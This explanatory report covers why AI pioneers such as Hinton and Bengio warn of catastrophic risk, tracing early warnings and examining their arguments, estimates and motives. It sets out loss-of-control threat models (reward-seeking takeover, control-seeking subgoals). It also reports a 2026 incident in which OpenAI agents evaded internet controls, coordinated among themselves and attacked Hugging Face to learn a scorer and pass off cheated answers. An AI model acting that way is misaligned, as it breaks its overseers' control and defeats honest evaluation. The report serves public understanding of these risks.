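# Why researchers who built modern AI warn of catastrophe, and how their field has responded

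## The researchers, the risks they describe and the field before 2023

Several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence publicly say that it could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Others of equal standing say it will not. The three people best known for the underlying method, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, and LeCun thinks they are wrong.

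The prize citation, printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits all three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the network produces the right outputs. A deep network stacks the units in many layers. *Neural Net Worth*, a profile written for the award in Communications of the ACM, describes what each of them contributed. Hinton helped develop backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and passes it backward through the network to improve the connections. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which detect the same feature wherever it appears in an image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity. In 2003, according to a profile in TIME,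 Bengio also showed that a network could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and is then trained further to give answers that people rate highly.

The builders include more people than the three laureates. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's, co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and became its chief scientist. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human ratings. The founders of the leading laboratories also count, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman is more an executive than a scientist, but few people have had as much say over what gets built. The group excludes philosophers and campaigners who give the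 same warnings, however good their arguments.

### The risks

In this report, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. P(doom), originally a half-joking term, is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There is no agreed method for making this estimate, and two people who both say 10 per cent may be thinking of different time spans.

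Loss of control is a less familiar idea than misuse or accident. Bengio explains it in University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) with the example of a tame grizzly bear whose keeper rewards it with fish. Once the bear is clever enough to open its cage, it does better by helping itself to the fish than by doing what the keeper wants. Similarly, if a trained AI system aims at as much reward as possible and is capable enough, its best course is to take over whatever controls the reward, including the people who could switch it off. Bengio's point is that the system doesn't need to be conscious to do this. It only needs to maximise reward. The argument's two conditions are open to dispute. A system that scored well in training may not aim at reward at all, and one that did might never get the chance to take control.

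### Early warnings

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical groundwork for computing, raised it in a 1951 radio broadcast quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that even if people kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. He did not think this was close. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 essay, he said that if it happened at all, it would be "within the next millennium".

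Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people might not realize in time that they needed to switch a machine off. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a checkers program at IBM that learned from its own games and could beat the man who programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play. The designer of such a program no longer follows the stages by which it reaches its moves, and it works much faster than he does. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it. Wiener also warned that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. His mild example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he thinks of stopping it.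 His other example was a machine that learns from war games when to fire nuclear weapons, and wins on points though the country does not survive. Much of today's writing on alignment restates his conclusion that, if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". Good (1966) gave the argument its standard form in a better-known paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person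 in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how soon it would arrive, a gap that critics still press.

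These men had an audience. In the early 1950s TIME's *Science* pages called Wiener a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened, but the businessmen cared about automation in factories and offices. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, finds the fear of machines in that decade mostly in films such as *2001* and *Colossus* and among cultural critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, who wrote about people losing their autonomy to technical systems. Engineers were harder to persuade. Arthur Samuel had written the checkers program on which Wiener built his case. Some twenty years later Samuel, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's and regretted his "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

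Wiener was also the first builder to write about his discomfort with that role. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he called the moral position of those who had started the new science "not very comfortable". He wrote that they could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima", and he saw no way to suppress it because the developments belonged to the age. Several people in later sections reason in nearly the same way.

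### The field up to ChatGPT

AI researchers paid so little attention to the risks partly because their systems barely worked. Bengio told University Affairs that in the 1990s programs could not handle basic tasks such as recognising handwritten numbers. Neural networks had an especially poor reputation. When Hinton began graduate work in 1972, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had given most of the field the impression that such networks were nonsense. He told Communications of the ACM that colleagues thought he was "completely crazy" to work on them. Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in identifying the objects in photographs, by a wide margin. LeCun said that experimental results, rather than theorems, had convinced people. Researchers who thought this way were unlikely to be alarmed by an argument about machines that nobody had yet built.

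The subject reached a wide public in 2014. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for caution. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called it thorough and erudite. Also in 2014, Stephen Hawking, the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that success in creating AI might be the last great event in human history. Many educated people found this silly. In January 2015, GBH's commentary *The Ethics of the Singularity* called the idea "science fiction" and added that nobody had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent".

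The future warners held a similar view. In the 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, LeCun said that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Bengio said that human-level AI might take "a very long time". Hinton worried about autonomous weapons, LeCun worried about state surveillance and biased corporate decisions, and Bengio had helped write a declaration on responsible AI, but none of them mentioned loss of control. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that Hinton, looking back in 2023, said a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but "most people thought it was way off", and that he had guessed 30 to 50 years or even longer. This is only his recollection of what his colleagues thought, but it fits what the three said at the time.

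### Main events, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek issue their warning |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, publishes its first open letter on AI |
| December 2015 | Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2019 | Hinton, Bengio and LeCun receive the 2018 Turing Award |
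| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Bengio signs an open letter asking for a six-month pause |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google; he, Bengio and the heads of leading laboratories sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
| October 2024 | Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics |
| January 2025 | An international panel chaired by Bengio publishes its first full report on AI safety |
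| October 2025 | Hinton and Bengio sign a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the attack |

Later warnings refer to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on very hard hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than its public products carry. Agents are language models that can run programs and take many actions in a row without a person approving each one. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and set up their own message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and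 that some 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off answers obtained by cheating. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI found out on 20 July that the agents were its own, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". People did stop the agents, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, so it was not a loss of control in the full sense. The episode matches Wiener's fear in that OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to find out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only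 at 7 to 13 July, so what is known about the preceding two months rests mainly on the company's own account.

### Accepting, feeling and acting

Researchers who accept the argument that AI might end in catastrophe do not always feel its force or act on it in public, and sometimes do so only decades later. Good accepted the argument completely. He wrote of extermination in 1959, then published a long paper full of suggestions for research towards building the machine that might cause it.

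Bengio had long counted himself among the "few nuts" who urged care, at least about misuse. But TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, and that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. He compared the experience to learning, after what had seemed a well-spent life, that he had been building a bomb.

Researchers who worry about the risks do not always say so in public. AI Business reports that Hinton did not sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. Bengio told University Affairs that many people had worried about the risks but kept quiet "for fear of being judged". If he is right, the field was in pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but each wrongly believes that few colleagues share it. Bengio was giving an impression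 rather than a count, but his remark is a reason not to read silence as disbelief. Signatures are also uncertain evidence of what people believe, since someone could support a pause out of concern about faked videos and still think the idea of extinction absurd.

### What a builder's warning is worth

People listen to Hinton and Bengio partly because they understand how these systems learn and can tell a real advance from a good demonstration. They also listen because the warnings are what lawyers call statements against interest, which courts give extra weight because people seldom invent admissions that harm them. Hinton gave up his post at Google and said that a part of him regretted his life's work, and it is hard to see what he stood to gain by making that up.

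Knowing how to build a neural network is different from knowing what societies will do with it or what much stronger systems will be like. The builders admit they misjudged how fast their technology would advance, and having once guessed far too slow, they may now be guessing too fast. Expertise cannot settle the dispute either, because LeCun has as much of it as the two he disagrees with. All three spent decades trusting their intuitions while their field thought them foolish, and they turned out to be right. In 2019 Hinton advised young scientists to follow their intuitions whatever others say, because bad intuitions would doom them anyway. People with this history will be confident whether or not they are right this time.

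A statement against interest is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Speakers also differ in how much they stand to lose by giving the warning. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and his reputation was already made. A laboratory founder who says that his product might end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, and may be asking for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. The same test applies to people who reject the warning. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told an interviewer in 2023 that machines would not dominate humans simply because they were smarter. He lost nothing by saying so, which is a reason to give his word less weight, but his job does not affect whether his argument is sound.

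## Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where he had worked for ten years. Until shortly before then, he had worried only about how people would use AI. He feared autonomous weapons and the prospect of leaders such as Vladimir Putin using AI to mass-produce fake news. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview (Lazarus, 2023), he said that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and now saw a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He added that he had been unable to sleep for months.

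### What changed his mind

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the networks he was building, which he saw as feeble attempts to mimic them. Then PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. Explaining a joke requires saying what the listener expected and how the punchline upset that expectation, which looks a good deal like understanding. He concluded that this kind of network "might just be a much better form of intelligence", and that if so it would replace us. One model explaining jokes is thin evidence for such a large conclusion, and most of his case rests on what he had learned from his own research.

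In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to get neural networks to learn on cheap, low-power hardware. A brain runs on about 30 watts, while large digital models use far more. Digital chips use much of that energy to make every operation give the same result on every chip. An analog computer does arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltages. This takes far less power, but each device behaves slightly differently.

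In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes two problems with the analog approach. The first is that backpropagation, the learning method he helped develop, needs an accurate model of the calculation the network has just performed, which nobody has for a machine full of quirks. No learning procedure yet found for analog hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation. The second is that whatever an analog machine learns is fitted to its own quirks and is lost when that machine fails, which is why he calls such computation "mortal". Brains have both problems. Hinton had set out to make computers more like brains, but he came away thinking that expensive digital computers had an advantage brains could never have.

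Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, writes that Hinton had an "epiphany" when OpenAI released GPT-4, but Hinton himself names PaLM as the trigger. That means he was reacting to work inside his own company as well as to the public excitement over chatbots.

### How identical copies share what they learn

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that give the strength of each connection. Since digital hardware is exact, engineers can load the same weights onto a thousand machines and get a thousand identical networks. They give each copy a different part of the data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to do better on its own part. The machines then average these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average:

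new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 1,000) / 1,000

After this step the copies are identical again, and each has benefited from data that only the others saw. They repeat the step many thousands of times. The averaging works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. The connections in one person's brain have no exact counterparts in another's, and the same is true of analog computers. An analog machine can pass on its knowledge only through a process Hinton calls slow and painful, in which a younger machine imitates its outputs, roughly as a pupil does with a teacher.

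Linguists who compared 17 languages found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. A network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 16 trillion bits. Transmitting them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second is about ten billion times faster and would take 40 seconds.

The 13,000 years is how long it would take to dictate every weight in a brain-like network, which nobody needs to do to teach. Engineers can often store a network's weights in a quarter of the space with little loss, so many of the bits carry nothing of value, and the weights are not the same as knowledge. People never try to transmit their connections. A speaker relies on what the listener already knows, so a short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can change the listener's plans for the day. It would be fairer to compare how long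 each kind of learner takes to learn a given skill, which the 13,000-year figure does not measure.

Copies of a model share what they learn in this way only during training. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". But in ordinary use a chatbot's weights stay fixed while it talks to people, so what it picks up in one conversation does not reach the copies in other conversations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated much faster than people could, but they did it by writing messages in language, which Hinton considers a slow channel.

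Another of Hinton's arguments for digital learning compares the number of connections in the brain and in AI models. The brain has about 100 trillion. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put the models behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, yet thought that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He reasoned that if a network holds more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it may have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain has.

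The obvious objection is that GPT-4 read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime, whereas a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of it. Brains seem to be good at learning a lot from little experience, and digital networks at storing a lot of experience in few connections. Which is better depends on whether experience or connections are scarcer. Hinton replies that only the initial training is slow, and that once trained, GPT-4 picks up new things quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new result faster than a school student would. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it compares a trained network with an educated person and leaves out how much more text the network needed to reach that point.

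These objections don't refute his narrower claim that digital systems can pool experience in a way that people can't, and can keep what they have learned for as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights. Whether this makes them more intelligent than people is a separate question, and he is careful to say "probably" and "may soon" in his abstract.

### From fast learning to danger

Hinton knows that a system could learn a thousand times faster than people without wishing to harm them, and he gives separate arguments for the danger.

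Hinton's main argument concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself to reach the goal it was given. He argues that people will let AI systems create subgoals because that makes the systems efficient, and that more control helps with nearly any goal. He told Lazarus about a baby in a highchair who drops his spoon, waits for his mother to pick it up, looks at her and drops it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, which gets him everything else he wants. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a blunter version from September 2026, in which an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" without any bad actor involved. Hinton says there that the system's main concern is achieving whatever goal people give it, not their well-being.

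Control is useful for most goals, but a system won't necessarily seek it. Extra power does little to help achieve a modest goal, an attempt to seize power may fail, and training can penalise the attempt. The Hugging Face attack partly supports the argument that AI systems will seek control. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into another company, so they arrived at that harmful subgoal by themselves. But the subgoal was narrow and served the test they were taking, and there was no sign that they sought power in general.

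His other argument is evolutionary. If several very capable systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to humans may not help it do so. Gardels describes the same idea in Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford, where the system that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest. The argument requires systems that can copy themselves without permission, but at present companies decide which models to copy, and they choose the ones that customers like. Hinton also writes in his own abstract that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and wars because they "did not evolve". This is compatible with his evolutionary argument if evolution among machines has yet to start, but then the danger lies in letting it start, and people have some control over that.

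Hinton thinks hostile goals are likely if nobody works to prevent them, but that intelligence alone does not produce them. He can think of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, which works because evolution made the mother unable to bear the crying. By October 2026 he had turned this into a proposal that AI systems should care about people as a mother cares for her child. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he would have developers train a model on good behaviour first and show it bad behaviour only once it could recognise it as bad. Today they train on everything and then correct the result with human feedback, which he likens to painting a rusty car. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* points out that nobody has a reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human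 safety first.

### Why he left and why he speaks

Hinton called his reasons for resigning "complicated" and gave Lazarus three, though the usual story is that he left to warn the world. At 75, he was finding technical work harder because it requires remembering many fine details. He also wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside the company. Finally, he wanted to be free of the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation, even one that doesn't tell its people what to say.

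Retellings rarely mention the second reason, which complicates the view that Hinton was speaking out against his own side. He had sold his company to Google for $44 million. In the week he left, he praised Google for holding back its chatbots while it was ahead, and blamed Microsoft and OpenAI for forcing it to release them. He may well have been right about that. But his warning went against the industry's interests, and his own reputation as its founder, more than it went against Google's interests.

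Hinton had also left a job on principle in the 1980s, when he gave up a post in the United States over government funding of AI. Lazarus says the money came from the State Department, though most accounts name the Pentagon, which paid for much of American AI research at the time. He moved to Toronto in 1987, in mid-career and when his kind of research was out of favour, so the decision was probably a greater sacrifice than leaving Google. He was still concerned about military AI in October 2023, when he used a television interview to ask governments to commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023).

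Since then he has talked more about duty. In a 2026 documentary, he says he feels he has a duty because his reputation has made him a spokesman and he must use it to the full, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* translates the same remark as a readiness to risk his whole reputation. When The Telegraph asked him in October 2026 whether he feared the future of AI, he replied, "Yes, because I have children."

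Hinton now calls for stricter measures than he did in 2023. In May of that year he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" because of competition with China (Fortune, 2023), and said he had no simple solution. By November 2026 he wanted an agency like the US drug regulator that would require companies to show "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports this from a Guardian interview, and also quotes him on CNN calling it "foolish" to keep developing such systems before people understand how to live with them. He never explained how competition with China had become less of an obstacle.

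### What he says about regret

The New York Times reported, when it broke the news of his departure, that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. Other headlines, including the one on *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), left out the words "a part". Lazarus met him ten minutes after the Times story appeared and asked whether he regretted his work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton said. He mentioned the "standard excuse" that somebody else would have done it, then gave a better defence. Until very recently, he said, the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain, so the decision had been wise at the time, even if it turned out to be unfortunate.

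In January 2026 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something that was now extremely dangerous and that people weren't taking seriously enough. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* said in its headline that he regretted his life's work, but its text reports that he does not regret his role. Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε* has a fuller version of the remark, in which he says he would make the same decisions again if he had the same knowledge. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

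Most of these statements are compatible because they are about different things. Hinton is sad about how things have gone, thinks his choices were reasonable given what he knew, and thinks the world may end up worse off for having AI. The two remarks from May 2023 are harder to reconcile, but he had probably just not settled on a word for what he felt. The January and November statements differ mainly in subject, though the November one is gloomier. He had mostly defended his decision until then, and was now doubting the result.

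Hinton gives too much credit to the standard excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he recalled that critics of neural networks thought a network that starts with random connections could never learn anything complicated. Most of the field agreed with them, so few people were likely to take his place. Somebody would probably have succeeded once computers were fast enough, but perhaps years later, and Hinton himself says researchers badly need more years to work on safety. He does seem to know the argument is weak, since he calls it an excuse.

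### Where the figure of 10 to 20 per cent comes from

Hinton did not want to give a number at first. When Lazarus pressed him in 2023, he offered what he admitted was a sloppy summary of Pascal, that one should say 50 per cent when there are two alternatives and one understands very little about what is going on. That figure expresses ignorance and is not an estimate. It also depends on how one divides the possibilities, since someone who listed three outcomes would have to say 33 per cent.

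He later settled on a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within 30 years. Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře* reported that he raised this to between 10 and 20 per cent on BBC radio in December 2024. He has kept to that range, putting humanity's chances of survival at 80 to 90 per cent in November 2026, according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*.

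Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent partly reflects other people's views. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but gave the lower range to take into account the opinions of people he knew who thought it smaller. It is sensible to lower an estimate when well-informed colleagues have seen the same evidence and reached a lower number. But anyone who quotes his 10 to 20 per cent alongside his colleagues' estimates is counting the colleagues' views twice. The higher figure is a better guide to how strongly the technical argument itself persuades him.

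Hinton doesn't claim much precision for either. According to News.at, he told journalists in October 2026 that some people put the risk at zero and some at 99 per cent, and that reasonable people like him say there is a significant probability. He said his number expresses that, and also the hope that we shall probably be fine "if we do the right thing" (he was quoted in German). This condition makes the figure harder to interpret, because he has not made clear whether 10 to 20 per cent is the risk that remains after the world has done the right thing or an average over good and bad behaviour. The first would be much worse. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked the figure as unscientific that same month. Hinton would agree if Huang means that no experiment or data set produced it.

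### The radiologists

Hinton has made one famous forecast that people can check. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Programs that read scans are now common, and in some tasks they match or beat specialists, but radiologists mostly use them as aids. Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, compare the results with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

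Critics bring up this failed forecast whenever he predicts something, and they have a point. He was broadly right about what the networks would learn to do, but he misjudged how habits, rules and legal concerns would affect their use in hospitals. His forecasts of mass unemployment also depend on how institutions use the technology, so his standing as a scientist should add little to them. His argument about copies sharing weights concerns the subject he knows best. His forecast of extinction depends both on what the systems can do and on how companies and governments handle them.

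Hinton's mistake about radiologists does not show that he is generally too alarmed, because at about the same time he was underestimating the rest of AI. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him as saying, "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here." He expected AI to replace radiologists too soon and general intelligence to arrive too late. Because his errors ran in both directions, they are a reason to widen the range around his predictions rather than shift them all one way.

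Hinton compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a serious warning with limited damage, and expects an AI "Chernobyl" to follow. He gave this warning in a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). In Heute's more specific version, AI agents acting on their own could shut down the world's financial system for a week, and he thinks an incident of that kind is likely within the next year. He says the world would recover and might finally take the danger seriously.

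## Yoshua Bengio, who accepted the argument years before he acted on it

Bengio read the argument for the existential threat in 2019 and took it seriously, but carried on with his work for more than three years. Hinton says he ignored the threat until his own research alarmed him, so Bengio's case is a better test of whether an argument alone can change what a researcher does. Bengio described his experience in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never used the word. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and identity around doing something useful for society.

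### What he knew before ChatGPT

Bengio first encountered the idea about a decade before the essay, when one of his master's students, David Krueger, was already very worried about it. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he admits that he "didn't really pay too much attention". In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on how people might keep control of machines smarter than they are. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career.

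That year LeCun and Russell argued publicly on Facebook about whether a machine with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, a claim Hinton later illustrated with the baby and the spoon. Bengio took part, so he knew the objections as well as the argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of the exchange, thanks him in its introduction for "great facilitation".

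Bengio lists the beliefs that kept him comfortable. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also supposed that human-level AI would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet. These last two beliefs depend on human-level AI being far off, so revising that one estimate could undo most of his reassurance.

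The claim Bengio accepted in 2019 was probably weaker than the one he argues now. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he might have said people would simply build the machines to do what they want, and that Russell's book began to show him it was harder than that. In Turner's 2024 Live Science interview, *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, he says he knew there were bad scenarios "but I thought we'd figure it out", a view that would let someone keep working with a fairly clear conscience.

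### The winter of 2022–23

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He had spent years trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2. He found odd cases in which the program was incoherent, which suggested that it still lacked this ability. Within a month or two, however, its strengths impressed him more than its failures reassured him. Then GPT-4 reasoned visibly better, although its makers had probably changed little except the computing power, the data and the length of training. Bengio and several other researchers had published arguments that some ingredient was missing. But he had also spent over two years on a method that might supply it, so he had private reasons to think the remaining gap was small.

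Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Counted from 2023, that means 2028 to 2043. He was well informed, but the estimate was still a judgement, and he had just found that his previous one was badly wrong.

He signed the pause letter in March 2023. In the essay he connects that decision with misuse at least as much as with loss of control. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and a little inexpensive training could turn a harmless one into a malicious one. A program called AutoGPT had shown how easily a chatbot could become an agent acting on the internet. He then describes reading more about AI safety and concluding that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If the essay follows the order of events, he signed before he had fully worked out this claim, for which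 he is now best known.

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other", which makes their alarm more impressive than if one had persuaded the other. But their reasons are less independent, because by August Bengio was citing a talk Hinton gave in May for the argument that identical digital copies learn faster than people.

### Why he looked away

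Bengio blames his self-image for the delay. Scientists want to believe their work does good, he writes, and it hurts to think it may be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in a reassuring argument. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether that had really been his own reason. Bengio said it had, and added, "It's not money." His answer is believable because he stayed at a university while his peers took jobs in industry.

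He has since adopted the psychologists' terms. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" until, with ChatGPT, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1987) gave students an article claiming that caffeine was linked to a serious disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not describe as at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda added that people can believe what they want only if they find reasons that would look acceptable to an impartial observer. Bengio's reason was that human-level AI was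 far off, and most of his colleagues would have accepted it. After ChatGPT was released, he still wanted to think well of his work but could no longer rely on that reason.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, especially when one of them is about one's own behavior. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, whereas the students who lied for $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that what they had said was partly true. By this logic, a scientist who works for love of the subject may find it harder to admit that the work does harm than one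 who works for the salary.

The evidence for cognitive dissonance theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 39 laboratories repeat a related experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions did move towards what they had written. The theory predicts a larger shift when experimenters stress that students are free to refuse, but the study did not find one. The theory plausibly describes Bengio's discomfort, but it cannot prove that discomfort drove him.

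The same biases can affect converts. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than those who got in easily, although the discussion was deliberately boring. Bengio told Turner that it is hard "to go against your own church", and someone who has done so has a motive to value the new belief. In the essay, Bengio writes that biases are most likely still at work in his own thinking, and he asks people with strong positions on either side, himself included, to look at the emotions behind their certainty.

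Wiblin pointed out that sceptics explain away people like him and Bengio in the same way, by saying they have read too much science fiction. He said he finds this neither credible nor persuasive. Bengio agreed that the only honest course is to answer the arguments one by one. A researcher who wants a reassuring conclusion to be true may still be right.

### Which cause did the work

Bengio wrote the essay some months after the events it describes, when he had already taken a public position. His memory of his earlier views is imperfect. When Wiblin recalled that Bengio had called worries about loss of control "ridiculous" in 2019, Bengio thought he had probably meant only the *Terminator* films, with their time travel.

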